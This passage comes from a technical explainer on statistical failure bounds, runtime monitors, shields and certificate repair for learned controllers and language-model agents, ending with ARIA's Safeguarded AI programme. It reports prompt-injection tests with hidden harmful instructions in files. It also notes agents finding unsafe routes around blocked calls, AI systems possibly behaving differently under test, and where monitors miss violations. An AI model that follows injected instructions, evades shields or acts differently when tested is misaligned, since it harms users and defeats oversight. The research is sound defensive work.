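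No weighting was best for every fault. In an artificial test with a fault that started late and never stopped, equal weights took a median of 3,204 observations to detect the fault, and the best time-based weighting took 575. For temporary faults, only one of the five time scales raised an alarm in at least half of the runs.

They also took 16 neural-network policies and their certificates from Badings and colleagues' work on logarithmic certificates, and disturbed each system at three strengths. When they tested only whether V rises on average, the monitor that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs, compared with about 11% for the other two monitors.

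It is unclear how many of those alarms were correct. Giacobbe and colleagues slowed the systems' motion by a factor of 20 and weakened several of the controllers to get longer runs, but they didn't verify that the certificates still held for these altered systems before adding the disturbances. The 43.1% therefore shows that this way of betting produces more alarms on the same data, but it is not a detection rate. The control experiments are better evidence, because the exact average change in V is known at every step.

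### Interpreting alarms and silence

An alarm is evidence that V no longer behaves as the proof requires. The agent may still be safe, as in the corridor at u = 0.255, where the certificate is invalid but its bound still holds. In one artificial test, the certificate required a robot on a hill to advance by an average of 0.005 per step. A mild disturbance reduced the average to 0.00375 at the steepest point. The robot was still approaching its target, but more slowly than the certificate required, so the monitor's bet against the certificate was correct.

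A false-alarm limit of 5% does not mean that at most 5% of alarms are false. Suppose 100 sites each run a monitor with δ = 5%, and the floor changes at only one of them. We would expect up to about five false alarms from the other 99 sites, and only one site can raise a true alarm, so most alarms could be false.

The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence about whether the certificate holds. The theorem limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never bets, and so never raises an alarm, meets that limit. A working monitor may also miss a violation that is small or recent, or that affects states the agent hasn't visited.

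Some faults also leave no trace in the data before they cause harm. Suppose a fault moves the corridor agent straight into cell 6 on 0.5% of steps. Its failure risk rises to about 2%, but on average about 60 episodes pass before the first such jump. Until then, the data look the same as before the fault. To show that the certificate still holds, an engineer needs a confidence bound on the quantity that may have changed, such as the bound on u described earlier, which used about 230 counted steps.

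The monitor must also receive the true state. In one of the building tests, the controller's thermometer read up to 3 degrees too low, but the monitor received the correct temperature. A monitor using the same thermometer would have computed V for the wrong state. A vehicle with a dirty lens has the same problem unless its monitor can locate the vehicle another way.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar betting game but restarts it in every episode. The 5% limit then applies to each episode separately, so a fleet that runs 1,000 episodes a day could have 50 false alarms in that day. The monitor can also change its threshold during an episode of known length. A higher threshold at the start keeps the false-alarm limit, while a lower one gives earlier alarms but weakens the limit.

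Restarting the game suits long episodes, but it discards too much evidence in the corridor. With a stake of 2/3, a step toward cell 6 triples the wealth and a step toward the target divides it by 3, so the wealth always equals V. The monitor then raises an alarm when the agent reaches cell 5, which happens in 1.5% of episodes at u = 0.2 and 6.5% at u = 0.3. One such alarm is weak evidence about the floor, but it can stop the agent one cell short of failure. Cao and colleagues used their monitor this way on a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Linking alarms to a predefined intervention reduced the number of unsafe episodes and added only 0.43 milliseconds of computing per step.

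### Methods that adapt without an alarm

Some methods respond to a change by adjusting their safety margins. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with the conformal margin that the warehouse vehicle keeps from a worker's predicted path. For a target miss rate of α = 1%, this is a margin that 1% of past errors exceed. The adaptive method replaces this 1% with a level α_t that changes after every prediction:

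α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the worker was outside the margin and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.00495, which widens the next margin. It takes 99 correct predictions to undo this.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about how workers' behaviour changes. After T predictions, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(Tγ).

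For a starting level of 1%, this is 199/T, so after 1,000 predictions the guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 20.9%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 2% takes 19,900 predictions.

The guarantee also does not apply to any particular prediction or episode. A vehicle that makes 100 predictions a day could go six months without a miss and then have more than 180 misses in one wet week. If α_t falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite, which satisfies the formula but leaves the vehicle unable to move. After a long run of correct predictions, the method narrows the margin until misses happen again, because it is designed to produce a miss rate of exactly 1%, not at most 1%.

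Later versions respond faster but share this limitation. The method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) keeps the miss rate close to its target over shorter periods, and a modified version reaches the exact target in the long run. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also corrects past predictions as new data arrive, but its theorem concerns only the long-run average. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) examines how much prediction error this long-run requirement adds.

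Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, apply the idea to a robot whose friction, mass or other physical properties have changed by an unknown amount. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of fixed neural networks, and recalculates the weights from recent movements. When the robot is near a hazard, the shield works as follows:

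1. It draws several possible actions from the policy.
2. It predicts the next state for each action.
3. It subtracts an adaptive conformal margin from the predicted distance to the hazard.
4. It picks at random from the best actions that still have a positive distance. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest value.

The theorem bounds the long-run share of steps that violate the safety rule by δ + ε̄(1 − δ). Here δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds its margin, and ε̄ allows for steps where the shield finds no safe action. Even if ε̄ is 0, the δ of 2% used in the experiments allows 20 unsafe steps per 1,000. These could all fall in 2% of the episodes or be spread over every episode, so the theorem gives no useful failure bound for one episode. It also assumes that each prediction error stays within its margin with probability 98%, whereas adaptive conformal prediction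 guarantees that rate only as a long-run average.

The shield helped in simulation. Kwon and colleagues trained wheeled robots with physical parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with more obstacles and with parameters from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. Combined with a training method that penalises risky actions, the shield gave one of the best balances between reward and safety on all four tasks. Kwon and colleagues warn that users may trust the shield's probabilistic guarantees outside the conditions where they apply.

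### Stopping or falling back

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the agent and call a human, if stopping is safe. In the corridor at u = 0.3, this prevents later failures but not the three that typically occur before the alarm.

An agent that can't simply stop, such as a drone in flight, needs a backup controller. In the Simplex architecture, a long-established design, a verified backup takes over when the main controller becomes unsafe. But the backup's safety proof also depends on a model of the environment, so if a slippery floor caused the alarm, the backup must have been certified for slippery floors.

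*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that can warn before the agent enters a dangerous state, provided the system has no randomness. The monitor repeatedly calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach soon, and verifies the certificate only there. Suppose a vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds. Each check must then cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. If a check fails, the vehicle still has time to stop inside the region verified by the previous check.

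Checking only the states ahead can save a lot of computation, because the number of grid points along a single path doesn't grow exponentially with the number of variables. But the monitor has to check a region around the path, because the exact path isn't known in advance. The guarantee holds only if this region contains the system's future states. If a wet floor lets the vehicle slide further than the calculation allows for, the warning may come too late.

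### Repairing and recertifying

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use a monitor's warnings as training data. The monitor records every state where the agent is unsafe or the certificate breaks one of its conditions, and the agent's network and the certificate's network are both retrained on those states. The method assumes a system without randomness but doesn't require knowing its dynamics.

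They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original policy kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Retraining on unsafe states alone raised this to 96.61%, and adding the states where the certificate failed raised it to 99.13%. The share of time the certificate met its decrease condition, which here limits how fast the certificate's value may fall, rose from 45% to about 91%.

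A certificate that fails its own conditions 9% of the time doesn't prove anything, and Yu and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee for the repaired policy. They leave random systems to future work. Giacobbe and colleagues leave repair after an alarm to future work.

Repair with a proof is possible if the engineer knows exactly what has changed. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, consider a new obstacle in a known place, in a system with known dynamics and no randomness. They draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old policy and certificate everywhere outside it. Inside the box, the program tries three repairs in turn:

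1. It copies an existing certificate and recalculates only the last layer of the network. With the policy fixed, the conditions are linear in these weights, so a standard optimisation program can solve for them in seconds.
2. If this fails, it adjusts the policy as well.
3. If this also fails, it retrains both networks inside the box.

A verifier then checks the result, including every step by which the agent could enter or leave the box. It checks these crossings because two certificates that are each valid in their own region might not combine into a valid one at the border.

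The method succeeded on all four test systems, each with five new obstacles added one after another. Repair took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes for the first obstacle and under 90 seconds for most later ones. Retraining everything from scratch succeeded within two hours in only three cases, and local repair was 3.5 to 26 times faster in those cases, or 17.3 times on average. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average.

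Over 200 runs of one system with three new obstacles, local repair took 96 seconds of computing in total, while a shield that checked the agent's actions took 573 seconds. A shield may still be better for an obstacle that soon disappears, since Lv and colleagues designed local repair for lasting changes.

A betting monitor's alarm is evidence that the certificate's condition fails somewhere, but it doesn't show what has changed, which the engineer needs to know to repair the certificate. If the change is confined to known states, VeRecycle can recalculate the old certificate's guarantee by treating those states as failures. Otherwise, the engineer has to measure the new dynamics and look for a new certificate.

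Suppose the engineer stops the corridor agent after an alarm and records 470 new steps under supervision, of which 141 go toward cell 6. The upper bound on u is then about 0.337 with 95% confidence. A certificate a^(x−2) is valid for this u if a is slightly below 1.97, and gives a failure bound of about 6.7%. More measurements could bring the bound closer to the true risk of 2.8%, but no valid certificate can give the original bound of 1.23% until someone dries the floor or improves the policy.

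## Failure bounds for software agents built on language models

Baheri and Wei's bound on irreversible harm covers every language model used behind their shield, the filter that determines which tool calls the agent can execute. The bound therefore still holds when a company replaces the model inside its agent, which may happen every few months. They calculate the bound from ordinary logs, without knowing the environment's transition probabilities.

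### From a transcript to a few facts

The engineer uses a few true-or-false facts as the state instead of the transcript. In the file-system test, the four facts are whether the agent is in the protected directory, has write permission, has confirmation for the change, and has issued a destructive call. These facts have 16 combinations and the agent has six tools, including HALT, so there are only 96 pairs of state and call to consider.

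The certificate rests on four assumptions:

1. Markov assumption: given the current facts and the next call, the rest of the transcript doesn't affect the probabilities of what happens next.
2. Irreversibility: an episode that enters the unsafe set stays there.
3. Safe stop: as long as no harm has occurred, the agent can halt and hand control to a human without causing any.
4. Independence from the model: the environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model issued it.

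The irreversibility assumption mainly ensures that harm early in an episode still counts at the end. The safe-stop assumption is more demanding because an agent that halts halfway through a database migration may leave the database unusable. Independence from the model requires the engineer to record every argument that matters. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a production log are both "delete" calls, so the type of call or the facts must distinguish them.

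The engineer also has to list the possible results of each call in each state, though not their probabilities. The list can include impossible results, which may loosen the bound, but omitting a possible result makes the bound invalid.

### The worst model the shield allows

Suppose for now that the engineer knows the probability P(s′ | s, a) that call a in state s leads to state s′. Let H_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within the next k calls that any controller could cause from state s. A controller is whatever picks the calls, such as a language model with its prompts. H_k is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 after a halt. In every other state, H_0 is 0 and

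H_k(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) × H_{k−1}(s′),

where the maximum is over the calls that the shield permits in state s. This is the earlier backward recursion, except that it assumes the most dangerous permitted call at every step. If a read carries a 2% risk of eventual harm and a write carries 4%, for example, the entry for that state is 4%. A model that chose between them at random would face a risk of 3%.

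No model's risk can exceed H_k, even if the model remembers the whole transcript and chooses at random. It can only execute permitted calls, and under the Markov assumption the result of a call depends only on that call and the current facts. Its risk is therefore an average of values no greater than the maximum.

### Learning the probabilities from logs

In practice the engineer has to estimate P from logs. The number of records for each call can depend on the results of earlier calls. For example, an agent may abandon a tool after it misfires, which leaves few records of tools that misfired early. To prevent this from distorting the estimates, Baheri and Wei fix a budget of n records for each pair of state and call before looking at the logs. They use the first n records and discard the rest.

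For each pair, they consider every set of probabilities within a distance β of the observed frequencies:

β = √((2/n) × ln((2^k − 2) × R/δ)).

Here k is the number of possible results, and R is the number of pairs with more than one possible result. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities of every pair lie within these limits.

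The recursion then takes a second maximum, over the probabilities consistent with the logs. For each call, it shifts at most β/2 of the probability from the least dangerous results to the most dangerous. If a pair has too few records to meet its budget, the recursion treats the worst result on the list as certain, so missing data can make the bound too loose to be useful but can't make it invalid.

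In the corridor, we can treat each of the five cells between the target and cell 6 as a state with one action. Suppose each cell has a budget of 1,000 steps, and 20% of those steps went toward cell 6. At 95% confidence β/2 is 0.051, so u could be as high as 0.251 in every cell, and the failure bound from cell 2 is 1.1%. But in 20,000 episodes the agent would take only about 370 steps from cell 5, so that cell would miss its budget. The recursion would then treat reaching cell 5 as certain failure, and the bound would rise to 3.4%. Setting a lower budget of 300 steps for cell 5 in advance would reduce the bound to 1.3%.

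The theorem combines the two maxima. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, the calculated number is at least as large as the true probability of harm, for every starting state, every number of calls up to the limit T, and every controller behind the shield.

Baheri and Wei don't claim to be the first to cover every controller at once. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives a guarantee for every policy that complies with its shield, but it takes its data from a simulator that can sample each pair a set number of times. Baheri and Wei's method works with existing logs from an agent's normal use.

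### Choosing what to forbid

A shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero but is useless. The program therefore starts by permitting everything and forbids one call in one state at a time until the certified risk is within budget. It gives priority to forbidding calls that a competent agent rarely needs and whose removal lowers the risk a lot, and it tries to keep the goal reachable.

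The program can choose the shield using the logs that are also used to certify it. Unlike the earlier choice of the best of 20 tested policies, this choice requires no correction to the confidence level, because the confidence statement concerns only the environment's probabilities. If those probabilities lie within their limits, the bounds for all possible shields are correct at once.

The result may not be the least restrictive shield, and once a shield allows some risk, a single least restrictive one may not exist. Suppose the budget is 5% and an agent could make two different calls, each with a 4% risk. A shield can permit either call but not both, because making both would carry a 7.8% risk. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that shields that allow some risk can't keep both the strong safety and the strong permissiveness guarantees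 of classical shields.

### A test with known probabilities

Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a 7 by 7 grid, where they knew the exact probabilities and could check the answer. The agent had 16 steps to travel between opposite corners without entering the unsafe 3 by 3 block in the middle. Moves slipped with probability 0.16. Without a shield, the worst controller was almost certain to enter the block.

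From 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 0.10, the program built a shield with a certified risk of 0.072. The exact worst-case risk was 0.009, one eighth of the certified value. In 40,000 simulated episodes, a controller designed to cause harm entered the block at a rate of 0.010, while a competent controller and a random one had a rate of 0.000. The bound is loose because the recursion uses the most harmful plausible probabilities in every state at once. With 120,000 episodes, the certified risk of the same shield fell to 0.023.

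They then repeated the whole procedure on 100 new datasets at each of two sizes:

| Logged episodes | Datasets where the bound was correct | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 0.074 | 0.008 |

All 100 bounds were correct, so by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the procedure is right at least 97% of the time under these conditions. With more data, the true risk was higher because the program could permit more actions within the same budget.

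Discarding surplus records made the shield more restrictive. At 12,000 episodes it blocked 50.5% of state-action pairs, but it would have blocked 25.5% if the program could have used all the records.

### A file system and seven controllers

In the file-system test, the agent could cause harm in two ways. It could give itself write permission in the production directory before it had confirmation and then change or delete something there, or it could delete files elsewhere and then send a message. A scripted agent produced the 4,000 logged episodes and did neither in any of them.

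Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and tested each against a controller that tried to cause harm:

| Shield | Certified risk | Actual risk under attack | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
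| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Uses the confidence sets above | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The shield that treated the estimates as exact certified zero risk and failed completely. Harmful events had never happened in the logs, so it assigned them a probability of zero and forbade nothing. The method with confidence sets assumes that an untried call could be as bad as its worst listed result, and forbids the call if that result could lead to harm. All five shields let a competent agent complete 99% of its tasks.

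A certified risk of zero is surprising for a method based on estimates. It probably means the four or so forbidden pairs blocked every route to harm that the lists of possible results allowed. If so, this test mainly checked those lists and the blocking of calls, and the grid is the better test of the statistics.

The last shield then ran with seven controllers, which were the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models, each at two levels of randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them a file contained hidden instructions to do something harmful. Without the shield, between 0% and 84.7% of a controller's episodes ended in harm. With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. At 95% confidence, the rate of harm with the shield is therefore at most 2% for each controller and at most 0.29% on average over all seven.

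The table shows the scripted agent and the language models at their less random setting.

| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

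The largest model caused harm only when attacked, and 31 of the 39 attacks succeeded without the shield. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to give itself write permission too early. When the shield blocked the call and prompted the model again, the model often requested the confirmation it had skipped, so it completed more tasks. The smallest model always started with a forbidden call and never completed a task.

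These models are small and could only reply with the name of one of six tools. The theorem doesn't depend on model size, but a more capable agent that can write its own commands can affect a file system in many more ways. The engineer would have to describe all of them with the chosen facts and types of call.

Blocking calls may also work less well in more complex tasks. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe a study of customer-service agents in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. The agents had found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding rests on a single study. A recursion over whole episodes accounts for such routes if the facts can describe them, but it can't make the agent complete its task.

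### Do the facts capture everything that matters?

The Markov assumption is the weakest part of the certificate. Suppose a service locks an account after three failed calls, and the facts don't include the number of failures. Two transcripts with the same facts can then have different futures. The corridor had the same problem when u was constant within each episode but varied between episodes, and the true risk was almost four times the risk calculated from the average u.

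Baheri and Wei calculate how much a limited dependence on history can raise the failure bound. Suppose that for any two transcripts with the same facts, the probabilities of the next result differ by at most η, measured as the sum of absolute differences. For an episode of T calls, the bound then rises by at most Tη/2, which is the earlier additive rule for a change in the dynamics with d = η/2. If η is 0.01 and an episode has ten calls, the increase is 5 percentage points, which uses the whole 5% budget in the file-system test. For a task with 100 calls, η would have to be below 0.001 to stay within that budget.

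They also tested the assumption on the logs by checking whether the result of a call depended on the previous state, given the current one. They found no significant dependence in any of the 160 pairs they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. The test can detect a serious omission, since it found a dependence in 4 of 7 pairs when they deliberately removed the fact that records confirmation.

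The test can't detect a dependence as small as 0.01. The largest difference measured in the file-system logs was 0.08, which would add 40 percentage points to the bound if it reflected a real dependence. But shuffling the records removes any real dependence, and chance alone then produced differences of up to 0.20 in 95% of shuffles. To measure the probabilities of a call with two possible results to within 0.01, with 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the formula for β requires about 166,000 records for each kind of history compared.

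Looking further back makes the shortage of data worse. Comparing histories by the previous call as well as the previous state left too few records in the grid logs to test any pair. In the file system without the confirmation fact, the same comparison raised the largest measured difference from 0.18 to 0.63 but reduced the number of significant results from four to two.

More data from the same agent wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the assumption has to hold for every transcript that any permitted controller could produce, and the logs contain only those of the agent that wrote them. A new model might save a script in an unprotected directory and run it later, which the old agent never did. If the facts don't record the script, the certificate may be wrong for the new model even though every test on the old logs passed. Baheri and Wei state that their test can refute a set of facts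 but never certify one. They also recommend separate logs for choosing the facts and calculating the certificate, because the theorem assumes that the engineer didn't use the certification data to choose the facts.

### Changes that void the certificate

Replacing the model, rewriting its prompt or exposing it to hostile text doesn't void the certificate as long as the assumptions hold, but many other changes void it.

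| Change | Example | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A software update makes a call misfire more often | New logs |
| Interface | A tool accepts a new kind of argument | A new list of calls and results, and new logs |
| Permissions | The agent's account gains access to a second server | New facts or calls, and new logs |
| Facts | An engineer merges two directories into one fact | A new calculation, and another test of the Markov assumption |
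| Definition of harm | Sending any message before confirmation now counts as harm | A new calculation, if the existing facts can express the new harm |
| Length of the task | The limit rises from 10 calls to 20 | A new calculation |
| Response to the model | A server starts to treat some models differently | Separate logs for each group of models |

A new calculation is quick, since building a shield took only a few seconds in the tests. Collecting new logs may take weeks, and during that time the agent must either stop, run under a more restrictive certificate, or run without a valid one.

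### Models of one agent's behaviour

Other methods predict what a particular agent will do. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also reduces each state to a few true-or-false facts, but it learns a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another, without separating the agent's choices from the environment's responses. During an episode, a monitor uses the chain and the current state to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

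The monitor was tested on a simulated household agent driven by GPT-4o-mini. Without the monitor, 40.6% of episodes were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. With a threshold of 90%, stopping the agent reduced unsafe episodes to 2.6% but also reduced task completion to 10.4%. When the monitor instead warned the agent and let it continue, 14.1% of episodes were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks. A threshold of 90% therefore doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of episodes are unsafe, partly because the agent can ignore a warning.

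Wang and colleagues give a statistical guarantee that limits the error of the estimated probability of harm, not the probability itself. For the household tasks, their formulas require between 530 and 100,000 recorded episodes to estimate the probability to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. They used 30 per task and state that they did not aim to certify the models. Even with enough data, the guarantee would apply only if the facts satisfied the Markov assumption. An error of 10 percentage points is also too large to support a failure bound of 1%.

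*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) models an agent's actions separately from their results and updates the model while the agent runs. The proof of concept monitors RepairAgent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs. After each update, a standard verification program calculates quantities such as the maximum probability of a successful fix and the expected number of steps. These are estimates from observed frequencies without a confidence set, so they don't bound the real agent's success probability or step count. A high maximum probability of success is also weak evidence of low risk, because the agent may not choose the actions that achieve it.

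Koohestani leaves the choice of states to the developer, but later work tries to automate that choice. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds the states from execution logs. *ATLAS* (2026) infers hidden states from differences in what the agent does later, so the recorded observations don't have to satisfy the Markov assumption. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that short summaries often preserve an agent's performance in two text-based test environments, although the possible reduction varies widely between kinds of task. A summary good enough to complete a task may still leave out a fact that matters only for rare harm.

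### Bounds on one call or one answer

The facts a shield relies on may be uncertain. It can check whether an agent has write permission, but it may need an imperfect classifier to decide whether a file contains personal data. If the classifier is wrong, the shield looks up the wrong state, just as an agent with a dirty lens does. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate the highest probability that a call breaks a policy when the facts are uncertain and may be correlated.

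In one example, an agent redacts a file, merges it with a second file and sends the result to an outsider. The first file has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, the second has a 20% chance, and redaction has a 10% chance of failing. If these events are independent, the risk of a leak is 27.2%. In the worst case, redaction fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not, so the risk is 10% + 20% = 30%. The difference can be much larger in longer chains. Redacting a file twice reduces a 10% failure rate to 1% if the failures are independent, but the tool may miss the same item both times.

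The time needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster one that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. The bound covers the calls made so far and the one the agent proposes, but not later calls. It assumes that attackers can't change how often the tools fail.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a single answer, rather than an episode, is harmful according to a given classifier, with the model, prompt and sampling settings fixed. Their upper bound is the ordinary binomial one. In their experiments it ranged from about 4% to 28%, which is high because they generated only about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per test. An upper bound of 26%, for example, corresponds to 12 answers, none of them harmful.

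One method gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer without needing a confidence level. A language model gives an exact probability for each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. The program searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities, and the true probability of harm can't be lower than this sum. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, most of the lower bounds were far below one in a million. Such a bound can disprove a claim that a model never gives a harmful answer to a prompt, but it can't show that the model is safe. An agent also receives a new prompt after every tool call, so a bound for one prompt covers very little of an episode.

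| Work | What the number describes | If the language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei | Upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm in an episode, for any model behind the shield | Still valid |
| Wang and colleagues | Estimated probability that one agent stays safe, with a limit on the error if there are enough data | Needs new episodes |
| Koohestani | Estimated probabilities and running times for one agent | Needs new episodes |
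| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | Upper bound on the probability that a proposed call breaks a policy, given the calls so far | Still valid if the tools' error rates are the same |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Upper and lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt | Needs a new calculation |

### Can agent episodes count as a random sample?

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that standard sampling theory doesn't apply directly to language-model agents, because each step of an episode depends on everything before it and so the steps aren't independent samples. They also argue that the same instructions can produce different plans, which makes the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed data untenable.

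The binomial bound treats a whole episode as one data point, so dependence between the steps within an episode doesn't invalidate it, and neither does randomness in the model's answers. A fixed model that starts afresh on independently drawn tasks produces independent episodes. Independence fails when something carries over between episodes, such as the agent's memory or files it has left behind. The episodes also stop being identically distributed if the provider updates the model or customers start to request different tasks.

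Bensalem and colleagues suggest several partial remedies, including martingale bounds, which allow each observation to depend on earlier ones. Baheri and Wei apply a martingale bound to their logs, so their confidence sets don't require independent steps. Baheri and Wei still need the Markov assumption to turn those sets into a bound for future episodes.

The two papers also appear to disagree about what happens when a company replaces the model. Bensalem and colleagues say the company must estimate the probabilities again from new episodes, because they want to bound more than irreversible harm. They propose checking separately that a plan follows the user's intent and the rules, that the system is certified for the current conditions, and that the agent carries out the plan safely. If each check succeeds with probability 99%, then by the union bound all three succeed with probability at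 least 97%. But a shield that only blocks harmful calls can't guarantee that a plan follows the user's intent, and how often it does depends on the model that wrote it.

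## The proposal to require such bounds before deployment

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government, has built a £59 million programme around the idea that developers should prove a failure bound before they deploy a powerful AI system. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, made the case in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade companies and governments to use frontier AI (the most capable models) only inside systems with such bounds, and he did not propose a law.

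### From chosen questions to every plausible condition

Developers mostly rely on evaluations, in which an evaluator samples a model's answers to a finite list of questions and estimates how often they are unsafe. If the rate is low enough, the developer releases the model. Dalrymple objects that a low rate gives very little confidence about prompts outside the list. Users also build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, and no list can cover all of those programs. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke unsafe answers, has the same limitation, because people can't try every input.

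He would prefer a guarantee of the form

P(the trajectory is unsafe, given C) ≤ p for every C in I,

where I is an infinite family of plausible initial conditions of the deployment environment. An evaluation estimates one average, while this condition limits the worst case over the whole family.

With the earlier mix of starts in cells 2 and 4, the corridor agent fails in 0.95% of episodes and passes an evaluation with a 1% limit. But if the set I contains both starting cells and every u up to 0.3, the worst combination is a start in cell 4 on the slippery floor, where the agent fails with probability 17.9%.

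In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) add three examples to the case against relying on tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Finally, a driverless car might complete a million safe miles before other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They conclude that developers should assume distribution shift will occur.

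The last example is also a problem for proofs, because a mathematical model of traffic that assumes the old, cautious drivers is as out of date as the million test miles.

### What the gatekeeper checks

Dalrymple calls his proposed safeguard a gatekeeper. It would work in four steps:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the environment (a world model) and a safety specification. Humans audit every change to either.
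2. Other AI models search for a proof that the agent meets the specification in that world model.
3. A training loop turns a frontier model into a neural network that is easier to verify.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the proof. The developer deploys the agent only if the checker accepts.

The AI that finds the proof, like the learner that proposes a certificate, does not need to be trusted. Dalrymple lists reach-avoid supermartingales among the suitable kinds of proof, along with barrier certificates and several others.

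His example specification limits the probability of harm, relative to doing nothing, to less than 10⁻⁴. The world model runs twice with the same random events, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing. A run counts as harmful if at least one person is harmed with the AI controller but not with the other. In the corridor, an agent that does nothing stays in cell 2 and never fails. If reaching cell 6 hurts someone, the trained agent's risk of 0.37% is therefore 37 times the limit. The agent would meet the limit only if u fell from 0.2 to about 0.09.

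In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple also accepted weaker evidence in the form of estimates that approach the true risk as computing time grows. Such an estimate can still be too low when the developer stops the calculation, so it isn't a certified failure bound.

### What changed by 2026

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the gatekeeper needs would probably arrive without a dedicated team. The goal of the cancelled award was to train a controller that had a proved probabilistic bound and outperformed uncertified controllers on a complex simulated system.

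Nora Ammann then took over as director and rewrote the thesis in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million for machine learning went to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and turned the programme toward making society more resilient.

That judgement removes much of the original plan. Dalrymple had used a simple game-theoretic model in which the players believed the safe path would take 30 years and earn 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI, so none had a reason to cooperate. A successful programme was supposed to change those beliefs to 13 years and 6%, making cooperation rational.

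ARIA's programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Its post *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announced a £20 million call for projects that run in eight-week sprints. By December 2026, the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, listed eight projects sharing £22 million, with targets that include code on Android devices and the containment of AI agents. ARIA has cancelled its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, such as power grids and robots, but existing projects will run to completion.

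Work on supermartingales continued after the change. Ammann still lists them among the certificates the tools should support, and ARIA's *Funded projects* includes an active project on them led by Mirco Giacobbe, who also worked on the betting monitor.

### If the world model is wrong

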